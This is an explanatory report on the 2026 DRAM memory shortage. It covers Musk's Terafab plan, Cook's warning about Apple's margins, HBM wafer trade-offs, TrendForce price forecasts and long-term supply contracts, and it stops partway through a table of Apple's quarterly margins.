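# Elon Musk, Tim Cook and Tesla's Terafab plan in the DRAM shortage of 2026

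## What was reported on February 16, 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the fast working memory in phones, computers, cars and servers. In 2026 buyers could not get as much of it as they wanted because builders of AI data centers were taking a growing share of factories' capacity. Prices rose steeply and were still rising at the end of the year. Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple, and Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, were among the executives who spoke about the problem early on. Musk said Tesla would have to build its own chip factory. That project, the Terafab, now belongs jointly to Tesla and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

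The news agency Bloomberg gathered these remarks into a single article on February 16, 2026. Mochizuki (2026), in *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*, described a shortage that was already cutting into profits and upsetting company plans, and that was going to get worse. Three claims stand side by side in the article's second paragraph:

- Since the start of 2026 Tesla, Apple and "a dozen other major corporations" had signaled that the shortage of DRAM would constrain production.
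- Cook had warned that it would compress the margins on the iPhone.
- Musk had declared that Tesla was going to have to build its own memory fabrication plant.

Mochizuki quoted Musk immediately afterward: "We've got two choices: hit the chip wall or make a fab." He dated the quotation only to "late January" and gave no date for Cook's warning. The article doesn't list the dozen corporations, but it later mentions Cisco, Lenovo, Qualcomm and others, along with the problems each one faces.

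Musk and Cook spoke separately, and not in reply to each other, on their companies' earnings calls, where a listed company's managers take analysts' questions after publishing quarterly results. Tesla (2026) held its call on the afternoon of Wednesday, January 28, and Apple (2026) held its call on Thursday, January 29. The remarks were more than two weeks old when Bloomberg presented them together. Cook's job has since changed. On April 20, Apple announced that Cook would become executive chairman and John Ternus chief executive, and the July 30 call was Cook's last, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*.

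A shortened version of the story, The Star's *AI arms race fuels global memory crunch*, changed the dozen corporations to "a string of major manufacturers" and said Tesla "may have no choice" about building a plant, whereas the longer text had Musk declaring that it must. Neither version names the project. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026) had already used the name, spelled "TeraFab", on the evening of Musk's call. It described a plant for three different kinds of manufacturing: logic, memory and packaging. The "memory fabrication plant" reported in February covers only memory.

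### Chips, wafers and fabs

Logic chips perform computations. They include the main processor in a phone and AI5, the chip Tesla is designing for its cars and robots. Memory chips hold the data that logic chips work on. Nearly every electronic product needs both (a phone with a processor but no memory will not start), so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of the other.

DRAM stores each bit, a one or a zero, as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep renewing it, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. But DRAM is fast. Michigan Public's *Memory loss* (2025) gives the examples of keeping many browser tabs open and watching a video without stuttering. NAND, a type of flash memory, traps its charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power, but reading and writing take much longer.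 A phone therefore stores photos in NAND and copies them into DRAM when the owner opens them. The February warnings were about DRAM, though press reports often call both types "memory". Mochizuki did so in places, for instance when writing about the memory people need to store cellphone photos.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, often eight or twelve, with connections running vertically through it. The stack sits right beside an AI processor. The short distance and the large number of connections let data move much faster than it could from separate memory chips elsewhere on a circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor, comes with 192 gigabytes of HBM, which Mochizuki put at six times the memory a powerful personal computer needs.

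Because HBM is made of DRAM, the word "DRAM" can mean two things in the same article. When Mochizuki wrote that manufacturers were "prioritizing HBM over DRAM", "DRAM" has to mean all the other kinds, which are the memory modules in computers and servers and the low-power memory in phones. These are usually called conventional DRAM. Consumer devices use conventional DRAM, but so do the ordinary processors in AI servers, and *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), from the research firm TechInsights, found that AI servers were also raising demand for it.

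All of these chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits on each wafer in many layers over weeks or months, and the wafer is then cut into separate chips. A fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers on which it begins work. Its output in chips also depends on how large each chip is and how many of them work. The different kinds of DRAM compete for wafers, since a wafer used for HBM cannot also yield memory for phones. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei whose figures Mochizuki used, expected HBM to take 23% of DRAM wafer output in 2026, up from 19% the year before.

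One memory executive told Reuters that new capacity takes at least two years to build (Cyprus Mail, *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis*, 2025). Memory and logic need different production processes, so a logic fab cannot simply switch to DRAM.

Packaging, the step after the fab, encloses a chip and gives it connections to the outside. Advanced packaging joins several finished chips into one unit, such as a processor with its stacks of HBM. It needs its own machinery, and a shortage of packaging capacity can delay a product even when all its chips are ready.

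### Who makes DRAM, and how buyers pay for it

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In the last quarter of 2025, just before the Bloomberg article, TrendForce put Samsung at 36% of worldwide DRAM revenue and SK Hynix at 32.1%. Micron had 22.4% in the same ranking (Evertiq, 2026), bringing the three companies' combined share to 90.5%. That share had fallen to about 87% by the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), while smaller makers such as Nanya and Winbond filled gaps the three had left in older kinds of memory. Samsung also makes logic chips for other companies, including Tesla.

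The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, pointed out in *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that buyers in the United States have little choice beyond those three companies. A manufacturer that one of them turns away can try the other two.

A large customer normally agrees a contract price with the maker, which holds for a set period. The spot price is the current price of chips for immediate sale, and it can change daily. The two prices may be far apart, and a jump in the spot price does not change what a customer under contract pays until the contract comes up for renewal. A price figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of price it is. Mochizuki reported that the cost of one type of DRAM rose 75% from December to January, but did not specify the type or whether the price was contract or spot.

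Supply contracts also changed during 2026. A manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung had begun reviewing its contracts roughly every quarter, rather than the usual once a year. More frequent reviews expose customers to rising prices sooner. Later in the year, some large buyers instead signed agreements lasting several years. TrendForce estimated that price ceilings in such agreements covered nearly half of all purchases by the fourth quarter, Evertiq reported. In January, an analyst had asked Cook whether Apple might sign long-term agreements or rely more on the spot market, but Cook would not be specific, according to the transcript published by Six Colors (2026).

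A price ceiling in such an agreement protects the buyer's profit but does not by itself secure any chips. A guaranteed quantity keeps the assembly line running, though the buyer may have to pay a painfully high price.

### Shortage, margin squeeze and production constraint

In a shortage, buyers across the market want more at the going price than makers can deliver. Estimates of the DRAM gap varied. Avril Wu of TrendForce told Michigan Public in December 2025 that demand exceeded supply by 10%. Two months later, Mochizuki cited an estimate from the brokerage GF Securities that put the gap at 4% for DRAM and 3% for NAND, leaving out the low stocks in some industries. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because demand is hard to measure when companies that fear going short order more than they need. Mochizuki's sources described panic buying among carmakers.

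Even with an exact figure for the shortage, we would not know which customers were short of memory. If supply fell 4% below demand, every customer might receive 96% of its order, or the richest might receive everything they ordered and a few small firms almost nothing. A shortage can affect a particular company in two different ways, as an invented example of a phone maker shows.

The company plans to sell a million phones at $1,000 each. The direct cost of making one is $520, of which $50 goes on DRAM. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after such direct costs, so here it is 48%. (Apple's, for the whole company including its services, was 48.2% in the last quarter of 2025.)

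Now suppose the price of DRAM doubles and the company still gets every chip it ordered. It makes all million phones, but each costs $570 to make, and the gross margin drops to 43%. This is a margin squeeze. Customers notice nothing unless the company raises its prices, which would only partly restore the margin. At $1,050 a phone, the profit per phone returns to $480, but the margin is only 45.7% because that $480 is a smaller share of a higher price.

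The company would instead face a production constraint if the price of DRAM stayed the same but it received only 80% of the chips it ordered. It could then make only 800,000 phones and would lose a fifth of its sales, though its margin on each phone would still be 48%.

| What happens to the DRAM order | Phones made | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips arrive at the old price | 1,000,000 | $1,000 million | $480 million | 48% |
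| All chips arrive at double the price | 1,000,000 | $1,000 million | $430 million | 43% |
| 80% of the chips arrive at the old price | 800,000 | $800 million | $384 million | 48% |

The constrained company loses more money in this example, but its margin looks healthy, so an investor who watched only the margin would miss the loss. A real constraint usually lowers the margin too, because some of a manufacturer's costs, such as the upkeep of its assembly plant, do not shrink when output does. However, the example may overstate the loss, because a real company may have chips in stock or be able to redesign the product to use less memory.

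How much a DRAM shortage hurts a manufacturer depends on memory's share of the product's cost. If DRAM makes up 10% of the cost of parts, doubling its price raises that cost by 10%; if it makes up 30%, the increase is 30%. The research firm Counterpoint expected DRAM's share of the cost of parts in cheap smartphones to rise from 10% in early 2025 to as much as 30%. Mochizuki also reported Counterpoint's warning that the makers of these phones have little power to raise prices.

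A company can face both problems at once, and to some extent it can trade one for the other. The phone maker that is short of 200,000 chips might buy them on the spot market at $150 apiece, three times the contract price. Each extra phone would then cost $620 to make and still earn $380 in gross profit. Total gross profit would be $460 million, far more than if the company left those phones unbuilt, and the margin on the whole million would be 46%. A rich company selling expensive products can keep doing this for a long time, but a maker of cheap phones soon reaches a chip price at which an extra phone earns nothing.

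The exchange works only while somebody has chips to sell. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, warned that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods". At that point a company can make only as many products as it has memory for, however much money it has.

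## Shortage: how AI data centers took memory from other buyers

Memory makers had recently cut production when AI companies began buying HBM in large quantities. Sales of phones and PCs slumped in 2022 and 2023, DRAM prices collapsed, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made fewer chips until prices recovered. Companies that are losing money also tend to put off building fabs, which take at least two years to complete. Fabs postponed in 2023 would otherwise have been producing memory by 2025 or 2026.

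Orders for HBM were growing fast by the middle of 2024. Mochizuki reported that makers could charge more for it than for ordinary memory, and that in the three years after ChatGPT appeared they turned most of their manufacturing, research and investment toward it. TrendForce reported in *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) that the three big makers were giving their most advanced production capacity mainly to HBM and high-end server memory, which left less for PCs, phones and household electronics.

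### Why HBM takes so much silicon

A gigabyte of HBM takes up much more of a wafer than a gigabyte of conventional DRAM. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra cited a "three-to-one trade ratio with DDR5", the current standard memory for PCs and servers. By June 2026, Micron put the ratio above three and said it was rising with each generation of HBM, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron's rivals may have somewhat different ratios.

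Part of the extra area is needed because each chip in the stack is bigger than an ordinary memory chip of the same capacity. It has to fit connections that run vertically through the silicon and circuits that drive far more data lines. Makers also lose more chips, because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 89% of stacks will work; at 97%, only 69% will. Newer generations have taller stacks and more data lines, which helps explain why the ratio keeps rising.

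Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell processors, contains 13.4 terabytes of HBM. Mochizuki compared that to the memory in a thousand high-end phones, which is about right if each phone has 12 or 13 gigabytes. But the comparison leaves out that a wafer yields about three times as much conventional DRAM as HBM. The same wafers could have yielded about 40 terabytes of conventional DRAM, enough for some 3,300 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Nvidia also lists 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X, the low-power memory used in phones, which would be enough for another 1,400. One cabinet therefore uses capacity that could have supplied about 4,700 phones. Its successor, the GB300 NVL72, has 20 terabytes of HBM and the same 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X, according to Nvidia's specifications.

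TrendForce forecasts that HBM's share of the industry's DRAM wafers will rise from 19% in 2025 to 23% in 2026. If the total number of wafers stays flat, conventional DRAM will get 77 of every 100 wafers instead of 81, a loss of about 5%. Each wafer moved to HBM yields only a third as many bits as before, so total DRAM output, measured in bits, will fall by 3% even though fabs process as many wafers as they did in 2025.

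Total output still grew, because makers add some wafers every year and fit more bits onto each one. Micron told analysts in June 2026 that those gains were slowing, that HBM was taking up wafers, and that more capacity would need entirely new fabs. Meanwhile, demand rose steeply. Goldman Sachs estimated in November that total DRAM demand would grow 33% in 2026 and that demand for server memory other than HBM would grow 63%, as reported in *高盛：記憶體明年最缺 2028恐跌2成* (陳, 2026).

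That 63% matters because the shortage is often blamed on HBM alone. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reported that as cloud companies moved from training AI models to running them for customers, they built more general-purpose servers alongside the AI ones. Those servers use ordinary memory modules. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software, also increase the load on ordinary processors and their memory.

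Memory makers' incentives also changed. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, the kind of HBM then in use. A maker seeking the higher profit would keep wafers on DDR5 and stop moving them to HBM. That did little for phone makers, who were now losing wafers to both HBM and DDR5, since the DDR5 went mostly to servers.

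### How a 4% gap fits with a 75% price rise

GF Securities' estimate of a 4% gap can be consistent with a 75% rise in the price of one type of DRAM in a month if buyers hardly cut their purchases when the price goes up.

Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises 1%. At an elasticity of −0.1, a 1% price rise reduces purchases by 0.1%. If the elasticity stays constant, the quantity buyers want is proportional to the price raised to the power of the elasticity. If makers can supply only 96% of what buyers want at the old price, the price has to rise until buyers want 4% less. The new price divided by the old one is then 0.96 raised to the power 1/elasticity.

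| Elasticity of demand | Price rise that removes a 4% shortfall |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4% |
| −0.5 | 9% |
| −0.1 | 50% |
| −0.05 | 126% |

An elasticity of about −0.07 gives exactly 75%. These values are illustrative, not measured, but low elasticities are plausible over a few weeks. A phone maker can't leave the memory out, and redesigning a product to use less takes months. A cloud company that has already bought land, power and processors would lose more by leaving a data center unfinished than by overpaying for memory.

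The calculation doesn't prove that a 4% gap caused the rise. GF's estimate covers the whole market, whereas the 75% rise was for a single unnamed type of DRAM from December to January. The calculation also assumes that demand changes only in response to the current price, but demand shifted for other reasons that winter. Buyers who expect higher prices next month order more now. If they try to order 2% more to build up stocks, makers are supplying 96 units to buyers who want 102, and at an elasticity of −0.1 the price rises 83% instead of 50%.

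Sellers can make a shortage worse by waiting to sell. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that in October 2025 spot sellers were holding back stock, hoping for higher prices, and module makers had stopped giving quotes. Suh Young-hwan, who runs three computer shops in Seoul, told Bloomberg it was wiser not to do business that day because prices would almost certainly be higher the next. A growing number of retailers and middlemen were changing their prices every day. Micron's decision to end Crucial, its consumer memory brand, also set off what the head of the custom PC maker Falcon Northwest called a "stampede" for stock, Mochizuki reported.

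Because Samsung reviewed its contracts more often, these price rises reached larger customers within months, and those customers had a reason to order as much as they could before the next review.

Phone makers still held stockpiles averaging 12 to 14 weeks of memory in the third quarter of 2026 and had become less anxious to get price quotes, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026).

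### OpenAI and the 40% claim

In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply Stargate, its data center project. Press reports put the project's needs at about 900,000 wafers a month, or up to 40% of the world's DRAM output. Later accounts sometimes shortened this to say that OpenAI consumes 40% of the world's DRAM.

The companies had signed letters of intent, which record what the parties hope to do and usually leave the price, quantity and dates to a later contract. Until they sign that contract, neither side normally has to buy or deliver anything. The 40% was also an upper figure for a project that OpenAI had yet to build.

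The claim is implausible for 2026. TrendForce expected HBM to take up 23% of the world's DRAM wafers that year. To reach 40%, OpenAI would have had to buy all the HBM and more than a fifth of all conventional DRAM, which would have left no HBM for Google, Microsoft or Meta.

The letters may still have pushed prices up. A laptop maker that believed the reports had good reason to order early, whether or not OpenAI took delivery. TrendForce sharply raised its price forecast in the weeks after the announcement, but it attributed the increase to orders from cloud companies in general. The letters' share of that increase can't be determined.

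### Prices from late 2025 to December 2026

TrendForce publishes a forecast of contract prices for each quarter and often revises it. The revisions show how badly the surge surprised market analysts. In September 2025 the firm expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. By late November it expected 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026), published two weeks before the Bloomberg article, raised the forecast for the first quarter of 2026 to 90–95%.

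Price increases became much smaller after the middle of the year. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast 13–18% for the third quarter because PC and phone makers had reached the limit of what they could pay. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a fourth-quarter forecast of 10–15%. In October, however, TrendForce also passed on higher figures from other reports of about 80% for the second quarter, 40% for the third and 20% for the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

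| Quarter | TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM contract prices | Figures TrendForce cited from other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23%, then 45–50% | |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% | |
| Q2 2026 | | about 80% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | about 40% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | about 20% |

The columns may not measure the same thing. TrendForce's own fourth-quarter forecast was 15–20% with HBM included, close to the higher figure. If prices rose by 80% in the second quarter and by the midpoint of the final forecast in each other quarter, contract prices at the end of 2026 would be about 6.6 times their level in the third quarter of 2025. Using the higher figures for the last two quarters raises the multiple to 8.6.

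The makers' revenue provides a rough check on these forecasts. It rose 3.6-fold, from $53.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (the later figure is from 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%*, 2026). Over the same period, the lower forecasts imply that prices quadrupled, and the higher ones imply that they rose almost fivefold. The lower forecasts fit the revenue better, though revenue also depends on how many chips the makers shipped and what they charged for HBM.

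#### The dip after TurboQuant

On March 24, 2026, Google publicized TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while it works. In tests, it cut memory use for that data to a sixth and ran up to eight times as fast on Nvidia's H100 processor. Shares in Micron and several storage companies fell. Over the next few months, retail memory kits became temporarily cheaper, though they still cost far more than before the shortage.

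Contract prices kept climbing, with one of the steepest rises of the whole period in the second quarter, which began a week after Google's announcement. TurboQuant compresses a model's running record of the text it is processing, but the model itself takes up as much memory as before. A cloud company that can serve each user with less memory may use the freed memory to handle longer documents or more users. Retail prices might have dropped anyway, because by then many people had decided not to buy.

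In November, Goldman Sachs still named more efficient use of memory, which could reduce demand, and delays to data centers as the main risks to its forecast, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026).

### Long contracts for the largest buyers

By July, several American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that limited how far memory makers could raise their prices, TrendForce reported in *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Some agreements set a price range, which kept some sellers' fourth-quarter increases below the market average, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*.

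Capping one customer's price does not relieve the shortage and may worsen it. 第一财经 reported that the North American cloud companies generally ordered more server memory after settling their agreements, and that these extra orders did the most to raise contract prices in the third quarter. Customers without an agreement compete for the remaining supply. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as memory makers signed more such agreements.

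In October, Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) reported that industry sources expected the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. If this meant total output, it would contradict TrendForce, which expected the makers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter. The figure makes more sense as a cut in the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements.

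PC and phone makers are in a weaker position than the cloud companies. 蘇 reported that TrendForce expected memory makers to deliver the quantities they had promised PC manufacturers for 2026 but thought they might supply less in 2027. PC manufacturers therefore kept buying in the fourth quarter even though their own sales had weakened. Phone makers were cutting production, but phone memory remained scarce because memory makers kept moving capacity to servers.

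The agreements bind the customers too. Micron has signed 26, with strict obligations to buy or pay and $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments. Some fix a price or a range, while others have no pricing terms. According to 张, Goldman Sachs estimated that over the next two years conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32% to 54% below its main forecast before customers had a real financial reason to break their agreements.

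### What the hyperscalers are spending

According to Mochizuki, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $217 billion on capital projects in 2024 and about $360 billion in 2025. The February estimate for 2026 was $650 billion, about 80% more than in 2025. Amazon alone could spend up to $200 billion and Alphabet up to $185 billion. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast a larger increase for the major cloud companies: 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Growth of 98% would bring the four companies' 2026 spending to roughly $710 billion, though TrendForce may have counted a different group.

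Much of this money goes to more expensive memory. TrendForce estimated that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

By these estimates, for every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, with $93 going to memory and $105 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $297, with $202 going to memory and $95 to everything else. Spending on buildings, electrical equipment, networks and the rest would fall by about 9% that year despite a construction boom. To avoid that, companies would probably put off some memory purchases or spend even more in total.

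In November TrendForce lowered its forecast of DRAM revenue for 2027 to $1.153 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Some Chinese cloud companies had reduced their planned purchases of server DRAM outside long-term agreements. North American companies took much of that memory instead, so the makers lost little business, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). Chinese companies also cut their orders for storage drives, which use NAND, but additional American orders were too small to make up the difference.

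### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from mid-2027 to 2030. They are hard to compare because some forecasters define the end as when prices stop rising, others as when prices fall, and others as when everyone can get enough memory.

In one of the earliest forecasts, Karl Ackerman of the bank BNP Paribas expects supply and demand to approach balance as soon as mid-2027, about a year sooner than previously predicted, because new capacity will begin to open that year while demand for PCs and phones weakens. Cloud companies' spending in 2028 is also uncertain. Ackerman cut his target for Micron's share price from $1,700 to $775, and the shares fell 11% on November 24, 陳 reported. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

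TrendForce expects price increases to shrink during 2027, from 5–10% in the first quarter to 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. At the midpoints of those ranges, prices would end the year about 19% higher than they began it. In its main forecast, TrendForce expects the first broad price fall in the first quarter of 2028. The fall could come one quarter earlier if server purchases slow more severely and buyers start to use up their stocks, GeekRadar reported.

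Buyers had become somewhat more hesitant by late 2026. They were reconsidering their plans for 2027 and 2028 because US policy changes might slow data center construction and Nvidia might change how it helps finance smaller cloud companies, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). TrendForce could not yet tell how much this would reduce demand.

Goldman Sachs expects the DRAM shortage to worsen before it eases, and called 2027 the tightest year for supply in more than 15 years. It estimates a 4.1% shortfall for 2026, almost the same as GF Securities' figure from February.

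| Goldman Sachs estimates | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand for DRAM | 33% | 24% | 17% |
| Shortfall in supply | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Growth in CXMT's output, in bits | 48% | 36% | 32% |
| Change in SK Hynix's conventional DRAM price | | +32% | −19% |

The improvement in 2028 depends on supply growing 22% that year. 张 reported that CXMT, a Chinese maker outside the big three, is important to that calculation, and that Goldman also expects it to enter the HBM market in 2027. 김 (2026) reports in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* that Morgan Stanley also expects a turn in 2028, with new production lines starting up from the end of 2027.

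Goldman expects prices to fall in 2028 even though it still forecasts a small shortfall, because a smaller shortfall raises prices less. At an elasticity of −0.1, narrowing the gap from 5.1% to 1.2% would cut the price by a third, from far above normal to slightly above it. Supply would still be below what buyers would have wanted at the normal price. Goldman forecasts a smaller price fall of 19%.

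Some of the latest forecasts for the end of the shortage come from companies that sell memory. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent, SK Group, said in March that the shortage would last until 2030 and that wafer supply was 20% below demand. The consulting firm Kearney predicted in May that it would last at least that long. These forecasts will be right only if demand still exceeds supply after memory makers open new fabs in 2027 and 2028. Micron's managers expect supply to be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, but they have not predicted a shortage lasting until 2030.

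Memory makers' forecasts deserve some suspicion, because customers who expect years of scarcity will accept long contracts and pay in advance. But makers know their own construction schedules better than analysts do. Samsung plans to open an HBM plant in June 2028, about a year earlier than it first intended. SK Hynix has committed about 54 trillion won to two new fabs and moved the completion of its four-fab site at Yongin from 2045 to 2033, 张 reported. Even so, much of the capacity will arrive too late to help anyone who needs memory in 2027.

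### Why memory booms have ended in glut

All this construction also supports the opposing case. Memory prices have gone through booms and busts for decades. When prices rise, every maker builds because none wants to hold back while its rivals expand, and the new fabs open at about the same time. Once a fab is open, most of its costs stay the same whether it runs or not, so its owner keeps producing even when prices are low. Supply overshoots demand, and the makers cut production again, as they did after 2022.

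Because elasticity is low, a small shortfall can raise the price by half, and a small surplus can lower it almost as sharply. Stockpiles add to the risk of a price drop. If phone makers with 13 weeks of memory in stock decided that eight were enough and used up the other five over a year, they could make as many phones as before while buying about a tenth less memory. That reduction is more than twice the 4% gap that GF Securities estimated.

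Those who believe in a "super-cycle" think AI demand is so large and widespread that it has weakened or ended this pattern. The long-term agreements give their argument some support, because customers with prepayments at stake cannot cancel as easily as buyers could in earlier downturns. The shortage has also lasted longer than a brief panic would have. But people often believe near the top of a boom that demand will absorb all new capacity, and that belief encourages the kind of expansion that memory makers have now begun.

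In late November, investors were already preparing for a fall. Samsung's shares closed on November 23 at their lowest since March and SK Hynix's at their lowest since April, 김 reported, although both companies were still selling memory at exceptionally high prices. Goldman calculated that these share prices already reflected zero growth in cloud companies' spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below the bank's earlier forecast.

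The size of the fall is even less certain than its date. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* raised the possibility of a return to "pre-AI pricing" but advised readers to temper their expectations. Prices would have to drop about 85% to return to their level in the third quarter of 2025, if the lower series of price figures is right. Goldman forecasts that SK Hynix's prices will fall 19% after rising 32%, which would leave them slightly above the 2026 average in 2028. Even in a slump as severe as recent downturns, Goldman expected Samsung to keep 35% of its 2028 revenue as operating profit, according to 张.

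## Margin squeeze: what Tim Cook said and what happened at Apple

The margin squeeze Cook warned of took more than half a year to show clearly in Apple's results. Gross margin rose in the first quarter after his warning and slipped in the second. Excluding tariff refunds, which raised the later figures, it fell well below its starting level only in the third.

### The call of January 29

Apple's financial year ends in late September, so its first quarter runs from October to December. On January 29, soon after that quarter ended, Apple gave its forecast, or guidance, for the quarter ending in March.

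Snell (2026) published a transcript of the call in *This is Tim*. The first analyst to speak, Amit Daryanani of Evercore, asked whether Apple was comfortable that it could secure enough memory, and how higher memory prices would affect its finances over time. Cook replied that memory had had a "minimal impact" on gross margin in the December quarter and that Apple expected "a bit more of an impact" in the March quarter. He said the market price of memory was still "increasing significantly". He gave no forecast beyond March and said only that Apple would look at a range of options.

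Apple had already allowed for the March effect in its guidance, which put company-wide gross margin between 48% and 49%. It had just reported 48.2%, so the bottom of the range was only 0.2 percentage points lower and the middle was slightly higher. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said he was "pretty shocked" by the forecast, given what memory cost. Oreskovic (2026), in *Apple’s blowout Q1 results*, treated the forecast as a sign of Cook's skill with supply chains.

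Other coverage that evening made the warning sound stronger than it was. 9to5Mac's *Apple ‘looking at a range of options’* reported that Apple expected the March quarter to be "a very different story". It also presented two of Cook's answers as being about possible price rises, but one of them, about levers Apple could push, was a reply to a question about long-term supply agreements. Cook had said only that he "wouldn't want to speculate" about price rises.

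Cook said a shortage of main processors was limiting iPhone production. iPhone revenue had grown 23% in a year, far more than Apple had planned for, and shops and distributors had few phones left in stock. He blamed a lack of capacity at the "advanced nodes", the newest generations of the process for making logic chips, and named the three-nanometer generation in particular. When a Citi analyst assumed the bottleneck was packaging, Cook repeated that it was the node.

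He never answered the part of Daryanani's question about securing enough memory. We can conclude from the transcript that processors were limiting iPhone output in January, but not that Apple had all the memory it wanted.

### What Bloomberg kept and what it changed

Mochizuki wrote that Cook had warned the shortage would compress iPhone margins. The direction was right, since Cook expected memory costs to reduce Apple's margin more as prices rose.

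But Cook and Apple's chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, were discussing the margin of the whole company, which includes services such as the App Store and iCloud. Apple publishes separate margins for products and services, but none for the iPhone alone. The iPhone brought in 59% of revenue in the December quarter, so much of the effect of more expensive memory would probably fall on the iPhone. Bloomberg's wording is a reasonable inference, but Cook didn't say it. The paraphrase also left out that Apple expected only a small effect and was forecasting about the same margin as before.

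The more serious change concerns production. Bloomberg listed Apple among the companies that had signaled that a DRAM shortage would constrain their production. Cook had discussed a constraint and memory in the same answer, but he blamed the constraint on processors.

### Why the margin held up at first

Apple records the cost of a memory chip when it sells the device that contains it, which may be months after it bought the chip. If a company has chips in stock, a price rise therefore shows up late in its reported costs. Suppose it paid $10 a chip in winter, the price doubles to $20 in spring, and it has enough old chips for half of its spring production. Its average cost per chip is $15 in spring. By summer the old chips have run out and the average is $20, so its cost per chip rises by a third even though the market price hasn't changed since spring.

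Supply contracts at fixed prices delay the effect in the same way. Apple has said more about its inventory than about its contracts. On the July 30 call, Cook said that "carry-in inventory" had offset part of the rise in memory costs in the June quarter and would do so again in the September quarter, but that the benefit would shrink after that, according to the transcript in *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026). When an analyst asked on the same call whether Apple intended to sign multi-year memory agreements, Cook answered the rest of the question but not that part.

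Strong iPhone sales helped too. The margin on Apple's products rose 4.5 percentage points in the December quarter, to 40.7%. Parekh attributed the rise to mix, meaning that customers bought more of Apple's higher-margin products, and to leverage, meaning that Apple spread its fixed costs over more sales. In most years the cost of making newly launched products cancels much of this benefit in the December quarter, but this time it canceled less.

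Services, which had a gross margin of 76.5% in the December quarter and use little memory, accounted for the rest. Apple's overall margin rises when services make up more of its revenue, as they do every year after Christmas, when iPhone sales drop. Services were 21% of revenue in the December quarter and 28% in the June quarter. If the margins on products and services had stayed the same, this shift would have raised Apple's overall margin by about 2.6 percentage points.

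Parekh's figures imply that the product margin fell from 40.7% in December to 38.7% in March, and then to less than 37.6% in June, excluding tariff refunds. That is a drop of more than three points in half a year, while the company-wide margin hardly changed. Some of the drop is seasonal, because Apple loses leverage when it sells fewer phones.

### The margin quarter by quarter

| Quarter ending | Apple's guidance | Reported gross margin | Without tariff refunds |
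|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| March 2026 | 48–49% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
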